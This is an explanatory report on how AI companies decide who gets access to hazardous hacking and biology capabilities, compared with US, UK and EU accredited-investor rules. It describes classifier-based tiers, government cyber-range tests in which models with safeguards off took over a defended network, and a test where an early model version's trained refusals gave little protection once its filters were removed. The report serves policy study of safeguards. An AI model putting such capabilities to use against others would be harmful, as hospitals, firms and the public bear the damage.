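# Choosing Who Qualifies for Access to Dangerous AI Capabilities

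## Tiered access to dangerous AI capabilities and the two errors in choosing users

Tiered access means giving different users of an AI system different models, or the same model with different safeguards, based on what those users have shown about themselves. Safeguards are the refusals trained into a model and the automatic filters around it that stop it from helping with hazardous requests. As of late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both operate such tiers for hacking and biology. The general public gets the guarded version, and someone has to decide who qualifies for more. American regulators have faced a comparable choice for decades over private investments, which they open mainly to people with enough wealth or income.

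### Why the same ability helps and harms

A dual-use capability is a model's ability to do something that can be used for both protection and harm. Finding flaws in software is the standard example. A hospital's security team can use a capable model to find and repair flaws in the hospital's systems, while a criminal can run the same search to break in. The two requests may be identical, so reading them more carefully will not always distinguish them.

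In biology, Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos 5 on adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use as a delivery vehicle. The model predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, and it beat specialised protein models without any training aimed at the problem. This skill is useful for developing gene therapies, but Anthropic is concerned that it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. However, shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and predicting it is far from producing a finished weapon.

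A developer that cannot tell its users apart must either release a dangerous capability to everyone and accept the misuse, or withhold it from everyone and lose the benefits (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026).

Recent tests give a fairly concrete measure of the hacking capability such a release would hand over. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks on which it tests whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for its hardest range, a well-defended company network with no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished,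 and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, and one run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier, weakly defended range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main caveats: AISI had the models' safeguards switched off, nobody was monitoring the network and responding to the intrusion, and a mistake in the router's setup gave the models an unintended advantage at the start. The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real users. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. These results are weak evidence of what an ordinary subscriber can do with Astra. They come closer to measuring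 what someone can do once a company has lifted the safeguards for them, as it would in the upper tier of an access scheme. A run costs $168, which will not deter many people.

### One model, several sets of safeguards

A company can use one model for several tiers of access. Anthropic's arrangement, introduced in June 2026, shows the usual method. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. When a Fable user sends a request, classifiers (separate AI systems that look for potential misuse) examine it on Anthropic's servers. If they flag it as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic turns some of these classifiers off for approved Mythos users.

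Mythos 5 scores far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing working exploits, while Fable 5, with its classifiers running, performs about as well as Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic. Anthropic can also remove safeguards separately by subject. For biology researchers in its trusted access programme, which relaxes safeguards for approved users, it planned to remove the biology and chemistry filters but leave the hacking filters on. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) keeps the one-model design, and organisations apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

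Tiers can also give some users less access than the default. For accounts it assesses as higher risk, OpenAI makes GPT-6 Astra refuse a broader range of risky hacking requests than it refuses for everyone else. A user can therefore end up in a stricter tier without applying for anything.

The access a tier gives depends on which layer of protection the company removes, so two companies that both announce "relaxed safeguards for vetted users" could be offering very different things. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers several versions of one model. With all production safeguards in place, the model refused every request on a test about evading biological screening. With the outer classifiers off, an early version rarely refused, so its trained refusals provided almost no protection. OpenAI then supplied an updated version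 that refused every request even without the classifiers.

There may eventually be a cleaner way to provide tiered access. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* calls training separate models for different users the gold standard, but this is expensive. The paper tests a cheaper method, GRAM, that isolates subjects such as virology and cybersecurity during training. The largest model it tested had 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small compared with the systems that companies now restrict.

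### From structured access to the programmes of 2026

*Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the idea and gave it a theory before the models that made it urgent existed. Most of the debate at that time was about whether a laboratory should release its model's files or keep them secret. Shevlane argued that partial disclosure does not work for dual-use technology, because a recipient learns either too little to use it at all or enough to use it for anything. The alternative is to keep the model on the developer's servers and let people use it remotely, with access to some capabilities but not others. The developer can then watch how people use the model, block those who break the rules and withdraw a capability that proves harmful, none of which is possible once the files are on other people's computers.

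Shevlane distinguished "use controls", which govern who may use a system and for what, from controls that stop users copying or altering it. Some use controls are built into the software, while others are procedural, such as vetting users' backgrounds and records. In an early example, OpenAI required approval to use GPT-3, its 2020 language model, and sorted uses into generally safe, forbidden and case-by-case. Outside AI, firms that print DNA to order already had to screen orders in case a customer was building a weapon. Shevlane mentioned "tiered access for different types of actors" as one option among several but did not say how to sort the actors.

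*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) applied the idea to computer security under the name "differential access", aiming to give defenders a lead over attackers. Its suggestions for future research included classifiers that would let "trusted researchers" use hazardous hacking capabilities only with authorisation. Anthropic launched something similar a year later.

Newer schemes differ in what they sort. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) sorts models by power. It allows anonymous use of deliberately limited systems, requires registration and proof of identity for stronger ones, and reserves the most capable for vetted organisations with vetted purposes. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) sorts subject matter instead. Its 542 test prompts are divided into biology that should be available to everyone, potentially risky biology that should be available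 to verified researchers, and a narrow set of the most dangerous topics, which SecureBio thinks developers should restrict. Under either scheme, someone still has to decide what counts as "vetted" or "verified".

### The two errors

An eligibility criterion is a condition that a person or organisation must meet to enter a tier. The company wants to know whether an applicant will do harm with the access, but no register holds that information. It therefore checks a proxy, an easily verified fact such as the applicant's employer, in place of qualities that are hard to verify, such as intent or judgement.

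Proxies can produce two kinds of error. A false admission grants access to someone who will misuse it, and a false exclusion refuses access to someone who would have used it well. A false admission may end up in the news, but the losses from a false exclusion, such as a flaw that nobody found in time or an experiment that nobody ran, usually go unnoticed. A company that learns only from its visible mistakes will therefore become stricter over time.

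False exclusion concerns users, while the false positives that AI companies report for their filters concern requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% because the filters were stopping harmless questions. A user whose application is rejected loses every answer the higher tier would have given, rather than the answer to a single blocked question.

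### When to admit

There is a simple rule for weighing the two errors. Admit an applicant when

(1 − p) × B > p × H

Here p is the chance that the applicant will misuse the access, given all the evidence the company has. B is the benefit if the applicant is legitimate, and H is the harm if the applicant is not. The left side is the expected benefit of admitting the applicant, and the right side is the expected harm.

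B is the benefit that the higher tier adds to the ordinary one, so excluded users lose less when the ordinary tier is generous. H is the harm that access adds beyond what freely available tools already allow. Anthropic describes "uplift" in a similar way, as help towards serious harm that a malicious person could not have got elsewhere. H can therefore fall as open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download and run) improve, even if the restricted model stays the same. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models in hacking, and AISI has since found a smaller gap.

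As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 100,000 people apply for access and 20 of them intend serious harm. A check that catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest would stop 18 misusers and admit 2. It would also reject 4,999 of the 99,980 legitimate applicants, so over 99% of the 5,017 people turned away would have meant no harm.

Misusers are so rare in this pool that even a sound check with a small error rate fails far more legitimate users than misusers. Failing the check still raises the chance of misuse from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 279, while passing lowers it to roughly 1 in 47,500. Under the rule, a 1 in 279 chance justifies refusing somebody only if H is more than about 278 times B.

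The best level of strictness depends on H. Suppose the company could also run a stricter check that catches 95% of misusers and wrongly rejects 30% of legitimate applicants. If B is 1, the total loss is H for each misuser admitted plus 1 for each legitimate user rejected.

| Policy (illustrative) | Misusers admitted | Legitimate users rejected | Loss if H = 100 | Loss if H = 10,000 | Loss if H = 50,000 | Loss if H = 1,000,000 |
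|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | 20 | 0 | **2,000** | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 20,000,000 |
| Moderate check | 2 | 4,999 | 5,199 | **24,999** | 104,999 | 2,004,999 |
| Strict check | 1 | 29,994 | 30,094 | 39,994 | **79,994** | 1,029,994 |
| Admit nobody | 0 | 99,980 | 99,980 | 99,980 | 99,980 | **99,980** |

The best policy depends on H. The moderate check becomes worthwhile when H passes about 278, the strict check becomes the better choice near 25,000, and above roughly 70,000 the company should admit nobody. If B is $1,000 per legitimate user, those thresholds are $278,000, $25 million and $70 million of added harm per misuser. A fraudster who would do $50,000 of extra damage does not justify any check, while a gang that would do $10 million of damage justifies the moderate one. Someone whose access brings a 1 in 10,000 chance of a trillion-dollar epidemic adds $100 million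 in expected harm, so on these numbers the tier should stay closed until there is a better check. One company can therefore sensibly run a loose tier for some hacking tasks and a very tight one for some biology.

The rule depends on p and H, and nobody has good figures for either. It also treats legitimate users as interchangeable, though the maintainer of a program that millions of people run could do far more good with access than a curious amateur. Still, the rule helps show the value of a better proxy. If the moderate check caught the same 18 misusers but wrongly rejected 1% of legitimate applicants instead of 5%, it would become worthwhile at an H of about 56.

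Approaches to deciding who gets access fall into four groups. Institutional criteria admit people through an organisation, such as a security firm or a university laboratory, that can be held accountable for what they do. Competence criteria admit anyone who passes a test of relevant knowledge or skill, wherever they work. Identity and vetting criteria require applicants to prove who they are and what they intend, and may also check their background and record. The fourth approach gives everyone the same access and relies on controlling what the model will do in response to each request.

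## The dispute over whether wealth or knowledge should qualify investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must normally register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, and publish audited accounts and a description of the risks. It can skip most of this if it sells only to buyers whom the law presumes not to need the protection. Most of these buyers are people and organisations that the law calls accredited investors. An individual usually qualifies by being rich enough, and people have argued for decades about whether wealth is a sensible criterion.

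Unlike wrongly granting access to dangerous AI capabilities, wrongly qualifying an investor mainly harms the person admitted, who may be unable to judge a private investment or afford to lose the money.

### How US law arrived at wealth

The Securities Act of 1933 exempted sales that did not involve "any public offering", but Congress did not define the phrase. The Supreme Court interpreted it in *SEC v. Ralston Purina* (1953). Ralston Purina, a maker of animal feed and breakfast cereal, sold nearly $2 million of stock to its own employees between 1947 and 1951 without registering it. The company argued that the sales were private because it had offered the shares only to "key employees". The buyers included a stenographer, an electrician, a veterinarian and a foreman who oversaw the loading of feed.

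The Court ruled against Ralston Purina. The decision depended on whether the people receiving the offer needed the protection of registration, and the Court held that people "able to fend for themselves" did not. The company had not shown that its employees could get the kind of information registration would have made public. Senior executives might have qualified, because their jobs gave them that information. The Court did not base its decision on the employees' wealth.

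*Doran v. Petroleum Management Corp.* (1977), a federal appeals case, shows how much this standard differed from both modern tests. Doran, who had bought a stake in an oil-drilling partnership, was a petroleum engineer worth more than $1 million. The court held that his wealth and expertise did not settle the case, because expertise is little use to an investor who has no accurate information to apply it to. It sent the case back for the lower court to determine what Doran had been able to learn about the partnership.

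Companies found the standard hard to use because, before a sale, they had to guess what a judge would later think of each person who had received an offer. A wrong guess could force them to refund buyers. In 1982 the SEC adopted Regulation D, which replaced much of the guesswork with numerical thresholds. Its Rule 506 lets a company raise any amount from any number of accredited investors. An individual could qualify with a net worth above $1 million, or with an income above $200,000 in each of the previous two years and a reasonable expectation of the same in the current year. In 1988 the SEC added a joint income test of $300,000 for couples.

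The dollar figures have not changed since, but Congress and the SEC have altered what counts towards them and who can qualify without meeting them. In 2010, after the housing crash, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. Section 413(a) excludes the value of a person's main home from the net worth calculation, as the SEC's *Net Worth Standard for Accredited Investors* explains. Someone with a $900,000 house and $200,000 in savings qualified before the change but not after it.

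In 2020 the SEC began letting people qualify as accredited investors regardless of wealth if they held any of three professional licences in good standing: the Series 7 or Series 82, for people who sell securities, or the Series 65, for people who give investment advice. The SEC wanted the definition to better identify investors with enough knowledge and expertise for offerings that lack the protections of registration. ThinkAdvisor's *Sizing Up the SEC Accredited Investor Definition Changes* (2020) quotes the SEC's explanation that the old rule had used wealth "as a proxy for financial sophistication" and that wealth should not be the only way to show it.

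### Taking the investor's word for it

Regulation D has two versions of Rule 506, which differ in how much a seller has to check. Under Rule 506(b), a company may not advertise the offering, but it can sell to accredited investors if it reasonably believes they qualify. In practice this often means self-certification, with investors ticking a box on a questionnaire to declare that they qualify and facing little or no outside check. The company may also sell to as many as 35 other people who understand such investments, alone or with an adviser's help, but it must then give those buyers much fuller disclosure.

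The ban on advertising leads companies to do some of the checking that the questionnaire lacks. A company usually shows that it did not advertise by showing that it already had a "substantive" relationship with the investor. According to BCLP's *SEC Modernizes Framework for Exempt Offerings*, the SEC does not accept a ticked box alone as evidence of such a relationship. The company, or a broker acting for it, must have enough information to evaluate the investor's finances and sophistication, and must actually evaluate them. Waiting for a set period does not by itself create the relationship, according to SEC guidance quoted in Mondaq's *The Accredited Investor Definition*.

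Rule 506(c), in force since 2013, allows a company to advertise to anyone, but every buyer must be accredited and the company must take "reasonable steps" to verify it. Nixon Peabody's *SEC Guidance on Accredited Investor Verification in General Solicitation Securities Offerings* (2025) notes that these steps must rest on something other than the investor's own statement. A company might look at tax forms or bank statements, or get a letter from the investor's lawyer or accountant. Companies have raised far more money under Rule 506(b), which does not allow advertising. This suggests that many would rather give up advertising than verify their investors' status.

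The SEC made verification easier in 2025. Under its new guidance, a minimum investment of at least $200,000 for an individual or $1 million for an organisation can count towards verification. According to Troutman, the investor must also confirm in writing that they are accredited, and the company must have no sign that this is untrue. This is a reasonable check on wealth, since a person who can invest $200,000 probably is wealthy, but it is a little strange as a protection because investors can now avoid the paperwork by putting more money at risk.

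### The case for wealth

Defenders of the wealth test first argue that wealthy investors can better withstand losses. Young private companies often fail, and their shares are hard to sell, so an investor may lose everything or wait many years to find out. Losing $50,000 would take 1% of the wealth of a person with $5 million, but it could mean several more years of work before retirement for a person with $60,000 in savings.

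Money can also make up for a lack of knowledge. A rich investor can pay a lawyer to read the contract and an accountant to examine the company's books. An investor offering a large sum, unlike someone investing $2,000, has the leverage to demand answers from the company before investing, which restores some of the access to information that decided *Ralston Purina*.

A financial threshold is also easier to apply. A company can check whether an investor earned $200,000 last year with one document, and two companies using the same document will reach the same answer. Judging whether someone is sophisticated takes longer and exposes the company to a lawsuit if the investment fails. A vague standard wrongly excludes some people too, because a cautious company will turn away anyone it is unsure about.

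The weak point in this case is that the wealth test ignores how much of their wealth people invest. A retired couple can put all of their $1.1 million in savings into one start-up, even though the money has to last for the rest of their lives. Regulation Crowdfunding, which took effect in 2016 and covers small online offerings, addressed this problem by letting anyone invest but capping the amount that a non-accredited person could put in each year at a share of income or net worth. Such a cap limits losses without requiring anyone to decide who is competent.

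### The case for knowledge

Critics say the wealth test admits people who may know little about investing and excludes people who know a lot. Someone who inherited $3 million last month qualifies, but a business school lecturer who teaches start-up finance, earns $120,000 a year, and has modest savings and no licence does not. *SEC floats CFP route to accredited investor status, fund rules refresh* (Almazora, 2026) reports that SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in September 2026 that financial thresholds "are not the sole indicators" of a person's ability to evaluate an investment. His fellow commissioner Hester Peirce was harsher, joking in remarks carried by Targeted News Service that AI has "a more sinister meaning" at the SEC, where it stands for accredited investor.

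A wealth test also raises a concern about fairness, because if private companies produce some of the best returns, reserving them for the rich helps the rich get richer. Vlad Tenev, the chief executive of the brokerage Robinhood, made this argument in the *Wall Street Journal* on 30 November 2026. *Robinhood CEO Advocates On Behalf Of Accredited Investor Expansion, Exam* (Alois, 2026) quotes his point that Apple went public in 1980 at about $1.8 billion and Amazon in 1997 at under half a billion, while today's most valuable start-ups stay private for much longer. Ordinary investors therefore invest after much of the growth has happened. Robinhood would gain customers from a wider definition of who qualifies, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

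Apple and Amazon are a poor guide to what a newly admitted investor would earn, because the typical private investment does much worse than two of the most successful companies in history. For *Returns to Angel Investors in Groups* (2007), Robert Wiltbank and Warren Boeker collected 1,137 completed investments by American angel investors, who put their own money into very young companies. Of these investments, 52% returned less than the investor had put in, while 7% produced about three quarters of all the money returned. An investor who can afford stakes in forty companies has a fair chance of holding one of the rare winners, but one who can afford only two will probably miss them. Simply admitting more investors would therefore spread the returns very unevenly among them.

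### What knowledge cannot do

Consumer groups, including the Consumer Federation of America, object that knowledge doesn't help an investor absorb a loss. It also doesn't supply information that a company never disclosed, which was the point in *Doran*. On this view, an exam could make matters worse by persuading people with small savings that they are ready for a market where they can't afford the losses and lack the facts to judge an investment.

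Recent events give the point about missing facts some support. On 28 September 2026, two days before the SEC asked for comment on an exam, its staff published a statement about how funds value private assets. *SEC Takes Two-Track Approach to Private Assets* (Hunter, 2026) explains why these valuations are a concern. Private loans rarely trade, so a fund usually has to estimate their value from assumptions, and if the estimate is too high, new investors overpay. Some borrowers also pay interest by adding it to what they owe. The fund books this as income although it has received no cash, which can make its portfolio look healthier than it is. These are regulated funds, which disclose more than a typical start-up selling shares under Rule 506. A good exam could teach investors to ask about valuations and unpaid interest, but it could not make a company disclose them.

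Much of the disagreement is about what wealth is a proxy for. If it is a proxy for financial sophistication, as the SEC said in 2020, an exam is the better tool because it measures sophistication directly. But an exam can't show whether an investor could survive a loss, so it can't replace the wealth test if that is the test's purpose. The two sides often have different purposes in mind. Advocates of an exam show that rich people can be financially ignorant, which defenders of the wealth test can concede without weakening their case much.

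### What the SEC's survey found

The best evidence on who qualifies comes from *Exploring Accredited Investors and Private Market Securities Ownership* (Carman, Chin and colleagues, 2025), a study by SEC researchers and a colleague at NORC, a survey organisation. In January 2024, 6,392 members of a nationally representative panel completed the study's survey. About 12.6% of them met at least one of the criteria. Net worth qualified 9.7% of the population, personal income 2.8%, joint income 2.8% and a licence 1.7%, with some people meeting more than one criterion.

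The 1.7% figure for the licences is probably too high. Carman and colleagues compare it with industry records, which listed 628,392 registered brokerage representatives at the end of 2023. Another 401,000 people were registered as representatives of investment advisers, and 38.6% of those had taken the Series 65 exam. Together, that is at most about 783,000 people, or roughly 0.3% of American adults. Some respondents presumably misunderstood the question. Very few people qualify through the knowledge route that opened in 2020, so the definition is still a wealth test in practice.

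The survey also measured financial knowledge and experience. In the table, "other investors" are people who own investments but do not qualify as accredited.

| Measure | Accredited investors | Other investors | Non-investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual fund knowledge (out of 11) | 5.93 | 3.73 | 2.33 |
| Basic financial literacy (out of 3) | 2.47 | 2.09 | 1.33 |
| Numeracy (out of 3) | 1.60 | 1.37 | 1.14 |
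| Financial well-being (out of 100) | 64.6 | 55.1 | 46.0 |
| Uses a professional for investment decisions | 45.3% | 19.0% | 1.7% |
| Ever persuaded to invest by a promise of high or guaranteed returns | 16.6% | 10.1% | 5.8% |
| Reports owning a private fund or offering | 4.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Interested in new or private companies | 14.4% | 4.7% | 1.8% |

Wealth is clearly of some use as a proxy for knowledge. Accredited investors did better on every measure of knowledge, by margins too large to put down to chance. But they averaged only 5.93 out of 11 on a test whose statements include "It is possible to lose money in a stock mutual fund." The two groups of investors were close on numeracy.

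The two groups' scores also overlap a great deal. The survey's averages imply that other investors outnumber accredited ones by about five to one. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, about a fifth of the other investors know more about funds than the average accredited investor does. They make up around 13% of all adults, while accredited investors who score above their own group's average make up only about 6%. An exam with a pass mark at the accredited investors' average would therefore admit about two currently excluded investors for every accredited investor who passed, and around half of today's accredited investors would fail. This calculation is rough, and knowing about mutual funds is not the same as knowing about private companies, but it suggests that the wealth test wrongly excludes many people if the goal is to select for sophistication.

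The evidence only partly supports the claims that wealthy investors can absorb losses and buy advice. Accredited investors report greater financial security and are more than twice as likely to use a professional for investment decisions, but more than half of them do not use one. Their wealth is also not always money they can afford to lose. When the researchers left retirement accounts out of the net worth test, the share of people who qualified fell from 12.6% to 9.4%, so about a quarter of accredited investors qualify only because of their retirement savings.

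The finding on risky promises challenges the wealth test the most, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Accredited investors were more likely than other investors to say that someone had convinced them to invest by promising a high or guaranteed return (16.6% against 10.1%). The survey used this question as an indirect measure of fraud because people are reluctant to admit being defrauded. But the question also covers some harmless products with guaranteed rates, such as bank certificates of deposit. It also asks whether this has ever happened, and accredited investors tend to be older (45% are 60 or over, against 32% of other investors), so they have had more years to hear sales pitches. They probably also hear more pitches because they have more money. The comparison doesn't adjust for any of this, so it doesn't show that rich people are more gullible, though it does make it harder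 to argue that they need less protection.

This evidence gives little support to a knowledge test either. Accredited investors also score highest on financial knowledge, and that knowledge did not visibly protect them.

The percentages in the survey's table imply that about 60% of the people who reported owning a private fund or offering did not qualify as accredited investors. This probably has explanations other than a massive failure of self-certification. Rule 506(b) allows some sophisticated non-accredited buyers, other exemptions admit more, and some owners may have qualified when they bought but lost income since. People also misunderstand the question, and because the non-accredited group is so large, even a small rate of mistaken answers in it can produce more false owners than there are real owners among the accredited. Carman and colleagues say they cannot tell these explanations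 apart.

However, there seems to be real demand among people who do not qualify. By the same calculation, about two thirds of the people who said they were interested in investing in new or private companies did not qualify. Few people, qualified or not, currently own such investments.

### Thresholds that loosened on their own

The SEC has never adjusted the $1 million and $200,000 thresholds for inflation. They would now have to exceed $3 million and $600,000 to match their 1982 value. As prices and incomes rose, the share of American households that qualified went from about 1.8% in 1983 to 18.5% in 2022, according to an SEC staff report that Carman and colleagues cite. Their own figure of 12.6% counts individuals rather than households, so the difference doesn't imply a recent fall. No official ever decided that 18.5% was the right share, and it grew that large even though Congress had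 tightened the definition by excluding the home from net worth.

Whether the drift is a problem depends again on what the threshold is for. Allison Herren Lee and Caroline Crenshaw, two SEC commissioners, voted against the 2020 changes partly because the agency had again left the figures unchanged. They worried about retired people whose lifetime savings now met a threshold that once only the very rich could meet. People who want wider access can reply that the drift has let in millions of investors without any obvious disaster. But private offerings disclose so little that a disaster spread across many small investors would be hard to see.

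Tightening the rule also does harm, some of it to companies that need money. The economists Laura Lindsey and Luke Stein estimated this harm in *Angels, Entrepreneurship, and Employment Dynamics* by studying the 2010 change that stopped counting people's homes toward the wealth threshold. The change disqualified a larger share of potential angel investors in states where residents held more of their wealth in their houses. Lindsey and Stein found that states losing more potential angels went on to have fewer new firms and lower employment at small new firms than other states.

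This is useful evidence because the change came from the federal government rather than from anything start-ups did. But states where houses made up a lot of people's wealth also had distinctive housing markets, and the change came soon after a housing crash that itself hurt small businesses. The result therefore depends on how well the comparison separates the effects of the change from those of the crash. The study also doesn't estimate how much money the newly excluded investors saved by not backing companies that would have failed.

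### The exam the SEC is considering

On 30 September 2026 the SEC (2026) asked for public comment on letting people qualify by passing an exam. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, would develop it. Anyone aged 18 or over could take the exam, which would have about 75 multiple-choice questions, last two hours and cost about $100, according to Hunter. A pass would be valid for ten years.

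The SEC is separately asking whether to admit certified public accountants (CPAs), chartered financial analysts, certified financial planners, and holders of FINRA's licences for investment bankers and research analysts. *SEC Proposal Would Include CPAs as Accredited Investors* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the American Institute of CPAs supports admitting its own profession. Accountants can read a start-up's balance sheet, but the CPA exam concentrates on auditing, reporting and tax, and a balance sheet gives little indication of whether anyone will want the company's product.

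The credentials would change the number of people who qualify only a little. The United States has roughly 650,000 licensed CPAs and about 100,000 certified financial planners, and many of them already qualify through income or savings. The exam is a much larger change, because anyone can take it. It would cost $100 and last two hours, far less money and time than a professional licence, which normally requires months of study and, for the Series 7 and 82, sponsorship by a firm.

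The exam's effect depends heavily on details that are still undecided, especially its difficulty. An easy exam would amount to self-certification with a fee, but few people outside finance would pass one as hard as a professional licence, so it would do little to reduce exclusion. Letting a pass stay valid for ten years is also generous, since private markets can change a lot in that time and people forget what they learned. The SEC would need to follow both those who passed and those who failed for several years to find out how well a pass predicts good investment decisions.

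On the same day, the SEC also proposed letting investment advisers charge performance fees, which are a share of the profits, to any accredited investor. Almazora notes that this would remove the separate wealth tests that now apply to such fees. If the SEC adopts both ideas, 19-year-olds who pass the exam could buy into private offerings, and advisers could charge them performance fees. The SEC would then be treating FINRA's test of whether people understand private investments as a test of whether they can negotiate fees.

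Congress has been moving in the same direction. H.R. 3339, the Equal Opportunity for All Investors Act, would require the SEC to create an exam and FINRA to offer it for free. The House passed the bill 397 to 12 in July 2025. That December it voted 302 to 123 for the INVEST Act, which combines the exam with other measures to help companies raise money. Both bills then went to the Senate. The near-unanimous vote for H.R. 3339 suggests that qualifying through knowledge is no longer very controversial among politicians, even if consumer groups object.

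The SEC can add new credentials without waiting for the Senate. Its 2020 rule lets it do so by order after public notice and comment, without amending the definition each time. One criterion is that outsiders can verify the credential independently, so ease of checking affects the choice of knowledge tests as well as wealth tests. The comment period runs for 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and Alois reported on 30 November that the agency was still taking comments.

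### Self-certification in Britain and a mixed test in the EU

Other countries approach this differently, and an earlier SEC staff report on the accredited investor definition discussed some of their approaches, as Securities Law Blog notes. Britain relies much more openly on the investor's word. Its rules limit who may receive promotions for shares in unlisted companies, but people can qualify by signing a statement. One version is for people with at least £100,000 in income or £250,000 in assets, excluding their home and pension. Another is for "self-certified sophisticated investors", who declare relevant experience, such as six months in a network of angel investors, more than one investment in an unlisted company in the past two years, or recent work in private equity.

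Self-certification is cheap to run, and it lets people qualify through experience that wouldn't count under an American wealth test. But a dishonest seller can tell a customer which box to tick, and the signed form may then make the customer look responsible for the loss. Self-certification works best when the person signing has a reason to be honest. Investors have at least some reason, because their own money is at stake, but someone who wants a dangerous AI capability in order to misuse it has none.

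Britain also shows how hard it is to reverse threshold drift. In January 2024 the government raised the limits to £170,000 and £430,000 to make up for two decades of inflation, and it removed the route for people who had made more than one unlisted investment. Start-up groups protested that this would shut out many angel investors, especially women and people outside London, where incomes are lower. The government restored the old criteria in March, less than two months after the new ones took effect. Inflation loosens a rule without anyone having to decide anything, but a government that tightens it again has to take access away from people who already have it and will complain.

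The EU considers both wealth and experience. Under its MiFID II directive, which governs investment services, an individual who wants a firm to treat them as a professional client, with fewer protections, must normally meet two of three conditions: they made an average of ten sizeable trades a quarter in the relevant market over the past year, they hold a portfolio worth more than €500,000, and they have worked for at least a year in a financial job that requires knowledge of the investments concerned. An heir with €5 million who has never traded or worked in finance would not qualify. A former fund analyst would qualify with €600,000, or with €100,000 if they traded often enough and in large enough amounts.

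Requiring two conditions offsets some of the weaknesses of each proxy. Clients can still qualify without the wealth to absorb losses, since frequent trading and a job in finance are enough without the portfolio, and counting trades rewards activity rather than judgement. The directive therefore also requires the firm to assess the client's expertise, experience and knowledge, which the American wealth test does not. The firm must be reasonably sure that the client can make their own decisions and understands the risks of the particular transactions they have in mind.

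## Where the investor comparison holds for dangerous AI and where it fails

The investor rules of the United States, Britain and the EU exist mainly to protect the applicant, who could lose their savings in a bad start-up. Rules on access to hazardous AI have to protect everyone else, because someone who uses a restricted model to break into a hospital's network harms the hospital and its patients, and may profit from it. Several of the best arguments for the investor tests do not apply when the harm falls on other people.

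### Who bears the harm

An investor admitted to a risky investment gets the benefit and bears the harm. Investors who expect to lose money will usually stay away, so the rules only need to screen out people who misjudge their chances or whom a seller has misled. An applicant for a hacking model gets the benefit while strangers bear the harm, so the applicant's willingness to go ahead is no evidence that access is a good idea. A high price would not sort applicants well either, because a gang that expects to extort $10 million can pay more for access than a county hospital.

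The argument from personal liberty fails for dangerous AI too. Orcutt's *Amending Regulation D's Accredited-Investor Definition to Allow Natural Persons to Opt Out* proposes letting people who don't meet the SEC's definition waive its protection and invest anyway. That is reasonable for people risking their own money, but an applicant for a virology model cannot waive protection on behalf of everyone who might catch a virus. People who favour open access to AI can still argue that the benefits are large or that access restrictions don't work.

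An investor's losses usually stop at what they put in, but the harm from a misused AI model has no such limit. In both cases, the harm can fall on the person taking the risk and on other people. An investor who loses a pension may end up relying on family or the state, and a careless user of a hacking model may damage their own computers first.

### Paying for harm to others

The main defence of the wealth test for investors is that wealthy people can absorb their own losses. That ability is not by itself a reason to give someone access to dangerous AI. Its nearest counterpart is the ability to pay for harm done to others, from savings or through insurance.

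A user's wealth can affect how much they spend to prevent accidents. Suppose a freelance security tester with $50,000 in savings uses a model that writes exploits, and there is a 2% chance that a test escapes its target and does $5 million of damage to other firms. Isolating the tests would cost $2,000 and cut the chance to 1%, preventing $50,000 of expected harm. But a court can take no more than the tester's savings, so the precaution reduces the tester's own expected loss by only $500, and a tester who thinks only about money will skip it. A firm with $10 million in assets would pay for it, because it could be liable for the full $5 million and able to pay it.

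Lawyers call the freelancer "judgment-proof", meaning too poor to pay what a court might award. Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurer, examines in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* whether insurance can correct this for AI developers, though not for users. An insurer that would have to pay the $5 million has a reason to require isolation before selling a policy and to check that the freelancer maintains it. But insurance also makes the freelancer less careful, because the insurer now pays, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's requirements outweigh that effect.

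An access programme could sensibly require proof of insurance before allowing some kinds of hacking work, but many applicants might not be able to get cover. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through American business liability policies and that most clients haven't checked their cover. If insurers keep retreating from AI, as Allen (2026) describes in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the requirement would favour companies rich enough to pay for the damage themselves, which would bring back the wealth test.

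Liability also does little about deliberate misuse. A criminal who expects to escape the courts won't worry about damages, and insurers don't normally cover a policyholder's intentional crimes.

Nobody can pay for a catastrophe. A billionaire who caused a trillion-dollar epidemic could cover a thousandth of the cost, and no payment would compensate the dead. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. If the developer can't insure against such an event, its customers can't either. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that even governments couldn't pay for an existential disaster.

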